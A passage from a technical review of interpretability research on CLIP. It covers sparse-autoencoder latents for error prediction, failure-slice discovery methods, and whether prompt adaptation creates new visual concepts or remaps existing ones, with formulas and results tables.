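The third training stage may also contribute, because it changes the latents to separate right answers from wrong ones. It lowered the average label entropy from 2.60 to 1.96. If the logarithm is to base 2, as these values suggest, this is equivalent to a drop from about six equally common classes among a latent's top images to about four. Among the most strongly activated 1% of latents, the share whose top images showed a consistent class concept rose from 23.8% to 44.1%. Reconstruction hardly worsened, but the latents are no longer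 a neutral description of CLIP. Repeating the count with the ordinary autoencoder would show how much of the pattern existed before this stage.

Even if latents differed reliably between right and wrong answers, this would not show that they cause the errors. For example, blur might weaken a latent for arches and separately damage the information CLIP uses to recognise them. To test whether the latents cause errors, researchers could restore the weakened ones to their usual strength and count how many answers become correct, using equally active but unrelated latents as a control.

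### Correcting errors at run time

Ma and colleagues had the most success correcting errors caused by adversarial patches. When FailSAE attributes an error to an attack, their procedure slides a mask across the image. If covering a region raises the predicted probability of a correct answer above 0.85, CLIP classifies the image again with that region masked. This corrected 81.2% of the errors caused by patches on ImageNet. The procedure never edits a latent, so it would work with any sufficiently good error predictor. It requires the damage to be confined to one area, so it would not help with blur or with an ordinary confusion between two breeds of dog.

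They also tried editing latents. For a corrupted picture of a truck that CLIP had labelled "automobile", they set latents associated with "automobile" to zero, decoded the result and classified it again. If FailSAE still predicted an error, they removed more latents. CLIP's answer changed to "truck". This is their only example, and they give no success rate. The procedure could also introduce errors. If FailSAE wrongly flagged a picture of a car that CLIP had labelled correctly, the same steps would remove the evidence for the correct answer.

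*Beyond Interpretability* reports results for a run-time edit on whole datasets. The edit, called Visual Sparse Steering, needs neither labels nor an error predictor. It strengthens all the active latents in an image's embedding $z$ by the same factor:

$$z' = z + \alpha(\hat{z} - b_{\text{dec}})$$

Here $\hat{z}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is its learned constant and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. A final step restores the embedding's original length. With an autoencoder trained on unlabelled images from each dataset, zero-shot accuracy with CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder (in %) was:

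| | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 61.1 | 51.8 | 56.6 |
| Reconstruction in place of the embedding | 58.2 | 48.1 | 36.3 |
| Visual Sparse Steering | 64.5 | 52.7 | 58.1 |

The largest gain was 4.1 points, with the ViT-B/16 encoder on CIFAR-100. Each gain is net of any errors the edit introduced.

The gains may have little to do with concepts. The constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ is close to the average embedding, and a good reconstruction is close to $z$, so the edit is nearly $z + \alpha(z - b_{\text{dec}})$. This moves each image's embedding further from the average, and at the best setting for CIFAR-100 it roughly doubles the distance before the length is restored. Subtracting the average embedding instead would give almost the same edit without a dictionary. The paper derives this equivalence, but its main comparisons don't include the simpler edit.

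Choosing which latents to strengthen could in principle help much more. In another experiment, the researchers retrieved 50 similar training images for each test image. They then strengthened the latents that were more active in neighbours sharing the most common predicted class than in the other neighbours. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, this raised accuracy by 15.2 points, but applying the same procedure to the original embeddings raised it by 15.0. Across three datasets and two encoders, using latents worked better in four of six comparisons. The clearest advantage was on CUB, a dataset of bird images, where using latents raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points and using the original embeddings lowered it.

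The dictionary also has to suit the images. Steering with an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-100, CUB and Tiny ImageNet together lowered accuracy on aircraft from 24.9% to 18.6%. Skipping the edit whenever the reconstruction was poor restored accuracy to 24.9%, because almost no aircraft images were then edited.

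## Can latents find hidden groups of images on which a classifier fails?

A classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest x-rays may rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. It then tends to miss untreated collapsed lungs. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives this example of a failure slice, a group of images that have something in common and on which a classifier does unusually badly. A slice is hidden if no label marks it, because nobody can measure the classifier's error rate on it until someone thinks to look for it.

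### What counts as a failure slice

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, set two conditions. The error inside the group $S$ must exceed the average error by a chosen margin $\epsilon$:

$$e(S) > e(\text{all}) + \epsilon$$

The group must also be coherent, so that a person can recognise what its images share. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* that without this condition, the set of all misclassified images would qualify, and finding it would reveal nothing new.

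Average accuracy hides a small group because the group contributes little to the average. If a group makes up a share $q$ of the images, then

$$e(\text{all}) = q\,e(S) + (1-q)\,e(\text{rest})$$

With an error rate of 60% on 2% of the images and 4% on the rest, the overall error rate is only 5.1%.

Eyuboglu and colleagues compared the group with the remaining images instead of the average, and required a gap of 10 percentage points in their tests. The two definitions give almost the same gap for small groups. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares images with and without an attribute within one class. This is the safest comparison for latents, because otherwise a latent for dogs could look like a cause of failure only because dog breeds are hard to tell apart.

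All these comparisons need images from outside the training set. A deep network usually fits its training images so well that its few mistakes on them are a poor guide to how it will fail on new ones.

### Grouping images by embedding and error

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, finds and describes groups in three steps:

1. Compute an embedding of every validation image with CLIP or a similar model.
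2. Divide the images into groups with similar embeddings, correct classes and predicted classes.
3. Average the embeddings in each group, subtract the average embedding of the group's most common class, and choose the phrase whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the result.

The subtraction in step 3 keeps the description from simply repeating the class name. Step 2 fits a mixture model, which treats each group $S_j$ as a cloud of points in the embedding space. For images with embeddings $z_i$, correct classes $y_i$ and predicted classes $\hat{y}_i$, it maximises

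$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the model groups images by embedding alone. A larger $\gamma$ puts more emphasis on grouping images with the same kind of error.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known slices, using photographs, chest x-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the slices by making a subclass rare, linking a class to a cue, or mislabelling part of a class. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first to describe a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

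However, when the slice came from a link between class and cue, a baseline that only sorted images by true and predicted class did better than Domino. This makes sense if the cue causes most of the errors. For example, most waterbirds that a classifier mistakes for landbirds may be on land, so sorting by true and predicted class already groups them together.

Later methods form the groups differently. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* uses linear classifiers to find directions in embedding space that correspond to consistent errors. *LLM as Dataset Analyst* (2024) uses a language model to work out how a dataset divides into subgroups. On six broad ImageNet categories, its groups had an average error rate of 47.4%, about four points higher than Domino's.

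Yu and colleagues link each image to its nearest neighbours in embedding space, then search for a group of limited size whose images have high losses and many links to each other. They measured precision at 10, the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the known slice, on Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark. Their method scored 61.1% for rare subclasses and 47.4% for spurious correlations, compared with 52.5% and 36.2% for Domino.

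Zhang et al. (2025) point out in *GH-ESD* that a group of neighbouring embeddings may still not match any concept that people recognise. A dictionary of named latents might avoid this problem.

### Using a latent as a grouping rule

A latent divides any set of images into those that activate it and those that don't. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 images of one class, and a latent named "fog" is active on 80 of them:

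| | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Latent inactive | 920 | 68 | 7.4% |
| Whole class | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The group's error rate is 30 percentage points above the class average. Finding the group only requires counting errors, because the rule that defines it existed before anyone looked at the errors. The same rule works for new images and other classifiers, whereas Domino has to fit new groups for each classifier.

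The 40% is the error rate for images that activate the latent, which may differ from the rate for foggy images. Gannamaneni and colleagues, who used CLIP to label attributes, derived a correction for this kind of mismatch. Let $p$ be the latent's precision and $n$ the share of inactive images without fog. Then

$$e(\text{fog}) = \frac{n\,e(\text{active}) - (1-p)\,e(\text{inactive})}{p + n - 1}$$

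If fog appears in 60% of the active images and 2% of the inactive ones, the error rate on foggy images is about 62%. The formula assumes that the latent's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true of automatic labels. For instance, faint fog might fail to activate the latent and also cause fewer errors.

### The cost of testing thousands of latents

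Each latent in a dictionary of 49,152 can be tested for whether it picks out a group of images with an unusually high error rate. At the 1% level, these tests would flag about 490 latents even if none were related to the errors. Many of these false positives would sound plausible because of the latents' names.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each latent must pass at a level of about one in 4.9 million. The fog latent would pass easily, because the chance of finding 32 or more errors among 80 images drawn at random from the class is less than one in a trillion.

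A weaker pattern can pass the uncorrected test but fail the corrected one. For example, a latent active on 80 images with 16 errors has twice the average error rate, and chance would produce a result at least that extreme about 0.4% of the time. A latent active on only five images would fail the corrected test even if the classifier got all five wrong, which has a probability of about one in 110,000 by chance. The correction therefore makes it very hard to detect small groups, which are the ones that average accuracy hides best.

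A second set of images helps, because a researcher could use the first set to choose 20 latents and then test only those on 2,000 new images of the class, at a significance level of 0.05% each. The weaker pattern would pass comfortably if it again showed 32 errors in the 160 images where its latent is active. The new images also give a fairer estimate of the error rate, since the top latents in the first set ranked highly partly by luck. Searching for pairs of latents, such as "small bird" with "lake", makes the problem much worse, because this dictionary has about 1.2 billion pairs.

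### CB-SLICE: grouping errors by concept

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) looks for failure slices using a concept bottleneck instead of sparse autoencoder latents. For Waterbirds, the concepts are 112 human-labelled bird attributes and four types of background. For CelebA, they are 39 labelled face attributes, and the classifier predicts the sex label. For MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs, they are the indoor and outdoor labels plus concepts from an existing list, and CLIP marks which images show the listed ones.

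The method works on misclassified validation images:

1. For each concept, estimate how much the class prediction would change if someone set the concept to present or absent. Keep the ten most influential concepts for each class.
2. Group the errors by their scores on these concepts, favouring groups whose images share both the true concept labels and the model's predicted ones.
3. Describe each group by the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to it.

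If $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted probability of concept $i$, the score in step 1 is

$$T_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\,D(\hat{y}_{c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\,D(\hat{y}_{c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat{y})$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the original set of class probabilities, the subscripts show the value given to the concept, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The score has a blind spot. If the model is certain that an absent concept is present, $\hat{c}_i = 1$ and setting the concept to present changes nothing, so the concept scores zero.

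Konforti and colleagues measured precision at 10 and also purity, the share of the whole group that belongs to the known slice. With the concept and class layers trained together, the results (in %) were:

| | CB-SLICE, precision at 10 | Domino, precision at 10 | CB-SLICE, purity | Domino, purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83 | 62 | 76 | 24 |
| CelebA | 84 | 64 | 66 | 53 |
| MetaShift | 91 | 86 | 86 | 40 |

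The comparison favored CB-SLICE because it grouped only the errors, while Domino grouped all the images. In Waterbirds, the two known slices make up about 5% of the validation images but, judging by the accuracy in each group, about half of the errors. Splitting the errors by correct class alone would give an average purity of about 53% on Waterbirds and 72% on MetaShift. CB-SLICE does better than that, but by much less than it beats Domino. It also formed 8 to 10 groups on these datasets, compared with 4 to 7 for Domino, so it had more chances to match each slice.

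Access to concept labels can't fully explain its success. HiBug2, which searches for combinations of up to three concepts where accuracy is low, used the same labels and reached only 25% on both measures for Waterbirds.

The CelebA results are harder to interpret. Konforti and colleagues name women with heavy makeup as one of the two known failure slices, but they report higher accuracy for women wearing lipstick (98.2%) than for women without it (70.7%).

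The descriptions can be more informative than a background label. In one group of landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds, the main concept was "medium size", which was wrongly predicted. About 94% of the birds labelled as medium-sized are waterbirds, so this mistake pushes the model towards "waterbird". About 80% of landbirds on water were classified correctly, which suggests that the background alone doesn't explain the errors.

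### The unexpected digit error

Konforti and colleagues also built a task in which the model adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. They planted two failures by making the pair (2, 2) rare and colouring 90% of the (1, 1) pairs red. CB-SLICE recovered both, and also found an unplanned group in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2, and so answered 5 instead of 6. The concept scores favoured "2" and ruled out "3", so the model had definitely misread the digit.

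This diagnosis is useful, but it isn't clear that the group meets the definition of a failure slice. Its error rate is 100% only because it was made entirely of errors. A meaningful rate would also count the correctly classified images that fit the same grouping rule. The error rate for all (3, 3) pairs was about 5% or 7%, depending on how the model was trained, compared with 3% to 4% overall. Other pairs with a 3 on the right had error rates below 2%. Konforti and colleagues suggest that the misreading may be concentrated in an unusual way of writing 3, but they didn't measure the error rate for that style.

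Replacing their concepts with autoencoder latents would not be straightforward, because Step 2 uses the true value of every selected concept in every misclassified image, and latents come without true values. Someone would have to label the images or drop that part of the method. Dropping it would make it harder to tell whether an error came from misread concepts or from the class layer combining correct concepts badly.

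### Tests that use sparse autoencoders

One direct comparison between latents and ordinary embeddings comes from language models. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied groups of online comments in a dataset for detecting toxic language. An annotator confirmed whether selected comments belonged to a group, and a small classifier learned to recognise the rest. For a group based on the reader reaction "disagree", the best accuracies were:

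| Input from Llama 3.1 | Neural network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| Autoencoder latents | 82.2% | 83.0% |

Latents helped the linear classifier but not the neural network. The neural network gave the best result overall, using the original embeddings and only 250 labelled comments. The embeddings and latents came from different layers. Since the annotator already knew what the group was, the experiment is weak evidence about whether latents can find groups that nobody has thought of.

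*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) comes closest to a direct test on images. Choi and Lim trained an autoencoder with 32,768 latents on CLIP and kept the 3,103 that seemed interpretable, which also reduces the multiple-testing problem. For each class, they covered the part of the image that activated a latent and measured how much the image's CLIP similarity to the class name fell. They also measured the similarity with only that part visible. For "freight car", covering the train lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, while covering the railway tracks barely changed it. Latents like the one for tracks count as context, and those with unusually high average activation in a class count as possible biases.

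They then used the bias latents to retrieve images with each known cue. Precision at 10 was:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++, strongest bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 90% | 87% | 24% |
| ViG-Bias, a later method | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| ConceptScope | 100% | 100% | 74% |

NICO++ has six classes, each linked to its own type of background. ConceptScope has a substantial advantage on this dataset, though the ViG-Bias results come from the original ViG-Bias publication. But ConceptScope looks for cues in the training data and never uses a classifier's errors. It may therefore find cues that cause no failures, and it would miss failures unrelated to a common cue.

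In a separate experiment, Choi and Lim used latents to group test images. They divided the images in each ImageNet class by whether the class's defining latents and bias latents were stronger or weaker than average, then measured the accuracy of 34 classifiers on each group. Accuracy tended to be highest when both were strong and lowest when both were weak. Latents can therefore sort images into easier and harder groups, but Choi and Lim did not compare this method with Domino or any other grouping method.

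No published study appears to test whether autoencoder latents are better than clustering at finding groups of images on which a classifier fails. Ma and colleagues used latents to predict errors on single images but did not look for groups. A fair test would use the same classifier, validation images, CLIP embeddings and number of proposed groups for every method. It would compare autoencoder latents with Domino, the method of Yu and colleagues, latents from a random dictionary, and a simple split by true and predicted class. The settings that Eyuboglu and colleagues built would provide known failure groups, including rare ones.

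New images would then show whether each group's error rate exceeds the average by the chosen margin and how much of the known slice the group covers, which precision at 10 doesn't measure. The test should also involve people, because Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues point out that few evaluations have examined whether slice discovery tools help their users. Participants could read each group's name and predict which new images the classifier will get wrong.

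## Does adaptation create new visual concepts or reuse old ones?

When training improves CLIP's accuracy on a new set of classes, the adapted model may be detecting visual concepts that the original missed, or it may be detecting the same concepts but connecting them to the right classes (remapping).

Either change can correct the same mistake. In this invented example, CLIP compares a photograph of a king protea, a large pink flower, with two class names:

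| Latent | Activation | Weight for "king protea" | Weight for "globe thistle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pointed petals | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| pink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total score | | 0.7 | 0.9 |

CLIP wrongly predicts "globe thistle". Suppose adaptation adds a third latent, "woolly centre", with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5 for "king protea" and 0 for "globe thistle". This raises the protea score to 1.2 and corrects the prediction. Adaptation could instead increase the protea weight of "pointed petals" from 0.2 to 0.5, which raises the score to 1.3 and also corrects the prediction, using only concepts the model already detected.

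At the final embedding, the weight of latent $i$ for class $k$ is the dot product of its dictionary vector and the class-name embedding, $u_{ki} = d_i \cdot t_k$. If primes mark the adapted model, the change in the class score is

$$s'_k - s_k = \sum_i (a'_i - a_i)\,u_{ki} + \sum_i a'_i\,(u'_{ki} - u_{ki})$$

ignoring reconstruction error and the rescaling of the embedding. The first sum is the effect of detecting different things, and the second is the effect of remapping. At earlier layers the split is no longer exact, but researchers can still compare the activations before and after adaptation.

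### Adapting CLIP without changing its weights

The main study of this question adapts CLIP with multi-modal prompt learning, a method introduced in *MaPLe* (Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022). CLIP's text encoder turns a caption into a sequence of vectors, as the image encoder does with patches. MaPLe adds two trained vectors to each sequence, using a new pair at each of the first nine layers. Training adjusts the text vectors directly, and a linear layer at each depth converts them into the image vectors, so the two encoders adapt together.

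CLIP's weights stay fixed. The added vectors and linear layers contain about 3.6 million trained parameters, or 2.85% of CLIP's size. Training uses 16 labelled images per class and raises the probability of the correct class.

Khattak and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends beyond the training classes by splitting the classes of 11 datasets in half. They trained on one half, the "base" classes, and measured accuracy separately on those and on the unseen "novel" classes.

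### One dictionary for both models

Lim and colleagues compared CLIP before and after this adaptation using an autoencoder called PatchSAE, which they trained on ImageNet. It takes as input every vector output by the 11th of the image encoder's 12 layers, and an average of about 149 of its 49,152 latents are active for each vector. They interpreted each latent by looking at the images that activated it most. One latent responded to the written word "milk".

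Autoencoders trained on earlier layers had less informative latents. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the top latents in layer 11 represented the bridge itself, while those in layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape.

To find the typical concepts of a class, they counted where each latent was active. If $h_{ij}(s)$ is the activation of latent $s$ at position $j$ of image $i$, its count for class $c$ is

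$$A_c(s) = \sum_{i \in c} \sum_j \mathbf{1}[h_{ij}(s) > 0.2]$$

A latent active in 30 patches of each of 100 images gets a count of 3,000, while one active in three patches of each gets 300, however strongly it activates. Concepts that cover much of the picture, such as textures and backgrounds, therefore tend to rank above small details.

MaPLe suits this comparison because CLIP's fixed layers still process the patches, and each patch vector still has 768 numbers. A dictionary trained on the original model can therefore be used on the adapted one. This isn't true of every kind of adaptation. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dictionary trained on the original CLIP no longer fitted after all the image encoder's weights were updated.

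The added vectors change the activations, so the dictionary might have fitted MaPLe badly too. To check this, Lim and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on a MaPLe model adapted to ImageNet. They repeated their main masking experiment with every combination of the two autoencoders and the two classifiers, and the results were consistent.

### Removing the latents of a class

The masking experiment tested whether the latents matter for classification. Lim and colleagues ranked the latents for each class by their counts on the training images. On the test images, they either kept only the top $k$ latents or removed only those, rebuilt the activations, and ran the rest of CLIP.

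Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 68.25% without the autoencoder and 64.82% when full reconstructions replaced the activations, so the latents preserve most of the information CLIP uses for this task. Removing every latent lowered accuracy to 0.1%, as expected, because every image then has the same activations and the classifier assigns them all to the same one of 1,000 classes.

When Lim and colleagues removed the top latents for each class, accuracy fell sharply, and it kept falling as they removed more. When they kept only the top latents, accuracy rose with the number kept. Removing randomly chosen latents made little difference unless they removed very many. This control is weak, as it was with Joseph and colleagues' random latents, because a random set of 1,000 would include only about three of the latents active in a typical vector. Lim and colleagues' second control, removing latents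 that were common across the whole dataset, is more informative. It also had little effect, so being highly active is not enough to make a latent important for telling classes apart.

The top latents differ by class, so each test image needs the mask for a particular class, apparently its correct one. Keeping only those latents gives the classifier a hint about the answer, and removing them takes away evidence specifically for the correct class. Neither control has these effects. Applying a different class's mask would have shown how much of the effect comes from the hint.

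The hint matters less when comparing the two models, because both receive it. On the 11 datasets, MaPLe was consistently more accurate than CLIP when both could use only the same number of top latents. Accuracy clearly depended on which model did the classifying, but it changed little when the top latents were chosen using MaPLe's activations instead of CLIP's. This supports remapping, since the adapted model gives better answers from the same selection of concepts.

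However, the test doesn't show where the change occurs. Lim and colleagues switched the image and text encoders together, and MaPLe can also activate the same latents at different strengths or in different patches. Combining CLIP's original image encoder with MaPLe's class embeddings would have isolated the text encoder's contribution.

### How much the top latents change

The overlap test compares the top latents directly. For each class, Lim and colleagues set an upper cutoff based on the 50 highest counts and a lower one based on the 100 highest. A latent is "high in both" if it is above the upper cutoff before and after adaptation, "newly high" if it rises from below the lower cutoff to above the upper one, and "newly low" if it does the reverse. Latents between the cutoffs belong to no group. The counts below are normalised averages per class, so their relative sizes matter more than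 their absolute values.

| Dataset (base classes) | High in both | Newly low | Newly high | CLIP accuracy (%) | MaPLe accuracy (%) | Relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 11.18 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 53.45 | 56.16 | 5.82 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 21.72 | 31.19 | 12.10 |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.88 | 73.80 | 13.01 |
| Food101 | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.85 | 87.26 | 15.91 |
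| SUN397 (scenes) | 11.20 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 68.74 | 77.89 | 29.27 |
| UCF101 (actions) | 10.90 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 66.56 | 81.13 | 43.57 |
| Oxford Pets | 11.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 85.41 | 92.04 | 45.44 |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.12 | 75.17 | 47.03 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.61 | 73.07 | 53.08 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 11.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 92.57 | 97.49 | 66.22 |
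| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.32 | 88.07 | 72.69 |

The relative gain is the share of the possible improvement that adaptation achieved:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{adapted} - \text{zero-shot}}{100 - \text{zero-shot}}$$

Accuracy on Flowers102 rose by $88.07 - 56.32 = 31.75$ points, which is 72.69% of the possible $100 - 56.32 = 43.68$. This measure adjusts for starting accuracy, because a model at 92% has less room to improve than one at 42%. Caltech101 therefore ranks second with a gain of only 4.9 points.

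Flowers102 is the clearest case of remapping. Adaptation raised accuracy by almost 32 percentage points, yet practically none of the top latents changed. In Lim and colleagues' king protea example, the latents' counts before and after adaptation had a correlation of 0.99. With only the top two latents, MaPLe identified the flower but CLIP didn't.

In nine of the 11 datasets, newly high latents made up about 2% or less of the latents that were either newly high or high both before and after adaptation. Under this method, most of the gains came with little change in the most active concepts. The exceptions were EuroSAT, at 37%, and the texture dataset DTD, at 16%. These are two of the three datasets where accuracy rose by more than 20 points, and together they account for 38% of the total gain summed across the 11 datasets. Remapping therefore explains the gain on a typical dataset better than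 it explains two of the three largest gains.

The accuracies in the table are lower than those Khattak and colleagues published for the same method. They report a rise from 72.08% to 95.92% on the base classes of Flowers102, and from 56.48% to 94.07% on the base classes of EuroSAT. They used captions written for each dataset, which may explain part of the difference for the original CLIP. Their figures give relative gains of 85.4% for Flowers102 and 86.4% for EuroSAT, which would move EuroSAT from third place to first. Flowers102 would still combine a very large gain with almost no change in the top latents, but the ranking by relative gain depends on the set-up.

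### EuroSAT and DTD

EuroSAT contains satellite pictures of land in ten classes, such as forest and annual crops, and looks little like ImageNet. Lim and colleagues examined its class for herbaceous vegetation, where the correlation between the counts before and after adaptation was 0.82. Latents for aerial views in general were high in both models. Those that became highly active had more to do with the class itself, and some that faded had no relevance to it. (The appendix gives 42.61% and 73.07% as the accuracy on this one class, but these are the figures for all the base classes.)

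Their slides label this example as adaptation introducing new concepts, but "newly high" describes only how often a latent is active in one class. The dictionary learned all its latents from the original CLIP's activations on ImageNet, so CLIP must already have represented something along these directions in other pictures. Adaptation changed what the model detects in satellite images by making these latents active where they had been rare, but it reused directions that CLIP already had. This example doesn't show whether a concept entirely foreign to the original model would appear in its dictionary.

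DTD falls between EuroSAT and the other datasets. Its 47 classes describe textures, such as "lined", rather than objects. About 1.7 latents per class became newly high, compared with 8.9 that stayed high, and accuracy rose by 22 points. Both mechanisms may have contributed. A researcher could estimate each one's share by resetting the newly high latents to their original activations in the adapted model and measuring how much of the gain disappears. Lim and colleagues did not run this test. They describe the EuroSAT results as a reason to investigate whether adaptation can improve perception.

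### Classes that were not in the training set

Accuracy on the novel classes rose in seven datasets and fell in the other four. The table also gives the published results for those four (accuracies in %):

| Novel classes | CLIP, Lim and colleagues | MaPLe, Lim and colleagues | CLIP, Khattak and colleagues | MaPLe, Khattak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 66.46 | 60.63 | 74.89 | 74.00 |
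| EuroSAT | 62.42 | 55.77 | 64.05 | 73.23 |
| Flowers102 | 69.26 | 68.41 | 77.80 | 72.46 |
| Oxford Pets | 95.26 | 94.99 | 97.26 | 97.76 |

The fall on EuroSAT may be an artefact of the set-up, because the published results show a rise of nine points. Cars and flowers became harder to classify in both sets of results.

These losses fit the remapping explanation. In tests by Lim and colleagues on the novel classes of Stanford Cars, accuracy fell by almost six points, although 11.1 latents per class stayed high and only 0.16 became newly high. If the model still detects the same things in the pictures, accuracy probably fell because connections tuned to one half of the car models suit the other half less well. Losing useful concepts would probably have left more latents in the newly low group, which averaged 0.12 for these classes.

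### What adaptation of the text encoder can do alone

A more direct test of whether new visual concepts are necessary is to adapt only the text encoder. The image embeddings then stay exactly as they were, so any gain must come from remapping. Context Optimization (CoOp), an earlier method, does this by training the vectors that stand in for "a photo of a" in front of each class name. Khattak and colleagues list these accuracies (in %):

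| | CLIP | CoOp | MaPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102, base classes | 72.08 | 97.60 | 95.92 |
| DTD, base classes | 53.24 | 79.44 | 80.36 |
| EuroSAT, base classes | 56.48 | 92.19 | 94.07 |
| Average of 11 datasets, base classes | 69.34 | 82.69 | 82.28 |
| Average of 11 datasets, novel classes | 74.22 | 63.22 | 75.14 |

On the base classes, CoOp does as well as MaPLe on average. Even on EuroSAT, it gains 35.7 points, compared with MaPLe's 37.6, without changing any image activations. Most of the gain therefore did not require the concepts that became more active in MaPLe's image encoder. However, CoOp drops 11 points on the novel classes, so its connections are more narrowly tuned to the classes it trained on.

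This doesn't prove that MaPLe works in the same way. Khattak and colleagues also added trained vectors to the image encoder alone, which raised average accuracy on the base classes to 80.24%. Adding them to the text encoder alone gave 81.72%. Because the text embeddings were fixed in the image-only test, the gain there must come from changes in the image embeddings.

Such changes need not involve new concepts. In *Understanding the Multi-modal Prompts of the Pre-trained Vision-Language Model*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2023) studied trained vectors added as inputs to both encoders, without using a dictionary. The vectors could help by directing the class token's attention to the object, or by adding roughly the same information to every image in a dataset. Attention between patches changed little, which favoured the second explanation. They then replaced the vectors with a trained constant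 in each layer, which worked better than the original method with the same number of trained values.

A constant can improve a classifier without helping it to see anything new. If adaptation adds the same vector $b$ to every final embedding $v$, the score for class $k$ becomes

$$(v + b) \cdot t_k = v \cdot t_k + b \cdot t_k$$

before any rescaling. The last term is the same for every image, so it can correct a tendency to choose one class too often, but it can't separate two images that had the same embedding. Constants added at earlier layers can have more varied effects, because the later layers are not linear.

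On the text side, the class embeddings seem to change a great deal. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) applied SpLiCE's word decomposition to the class embeddings before and after CoOp training, using a dictionary of 10,000 common words. On average, only 1.6 of a class's ten highest-weighted words stayed in the top ten, and 6.8 fell below rank 100. EuroSAT changed most, with 0.3 of the ten words remaining, and its accuracy also improved most, by 60.3 points with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Across the 11 datasets, the correlation between the size of the change and the gain in accuracy was 0.64.

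Large changes in the text embeddings and none in the image embeddings fit remapping, but the changes in words are hard to interpret. For annual crop land in EuroSAT, "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten words, and "defend" and "baseman" entered. Each embedding was decomposed into about 450 words, so the top ten may account for little of it. Related words can also replace one another in the decomposition when the embedding has barely changed. Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the changes in the top ten. Decomposing slightly altered copies of the original embeddings would show how much of the change it explains.

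## Could these comparisons detect a new concept if one appeared?

Lim and colleagues trained a dictionary on the original CLIP and used it to compare that model with its adapted version. This dictionary can show that old latents became more or less active. It has no latent for a concept that the original model never represented, so the comparison would either show a new concept in some other form or miss it.

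### What a fixed dictionary does with a new direction

Take a dictionary with two latents, "pointed petals" with the vector $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$ and "pink" with the vector $(0,\ 1,\ 0)$. The original model turns a picture of a king protea into $(2,\ 1,\ 0)$, so the latents are active at 2 and 1. Adaptation then teaches the model to detect the flower's woolly centre, and the model represents this by adding a vector of length 1. The dictionary's output depends on where that vector points:

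| New vector | Adapted activation | "pointed petals" | "pink" | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$ | $(2,\ 1,\ 1)$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ | $(2.6,\ 1.8,\ 0)$ | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| $(0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$ | $(2.6,\ 1,\ 0.8)$ | 2.6 | 1 | 0.64 |

In the first row, the new concept goes entirely into the reconstruction error and the latents don't change. In the second, the error stays at zero and the flower only seems pinker, with more pointed petals. The third row mixes the two and is probably the usual case. PatchSAE has 64 times as many vectors as the space has dimensions, so almost any new direction will resemble some of them.

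In every row, both latents exceed the activation threshold of Lim and colleagues' overlap test before and after adaptation, so the test would find no change. If the flower had been white, "pink" would have risen from 0 to 0.8 in the second row and could have counted as newly high. A reader would then mistake a new concept for an old one appearing in a new place. The newly high latents in EuroSAT, the satellite dataset, could include cases like this.

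The masking experiment kept only the top latents, which discards the reconstruction error, and the adapted model was still more accurate. That advantage can't come from directions that the dictionary missed completely, but it could come from a new direction that the dictionary reconstructed from old latents.

### Checks that would reveal a new concept

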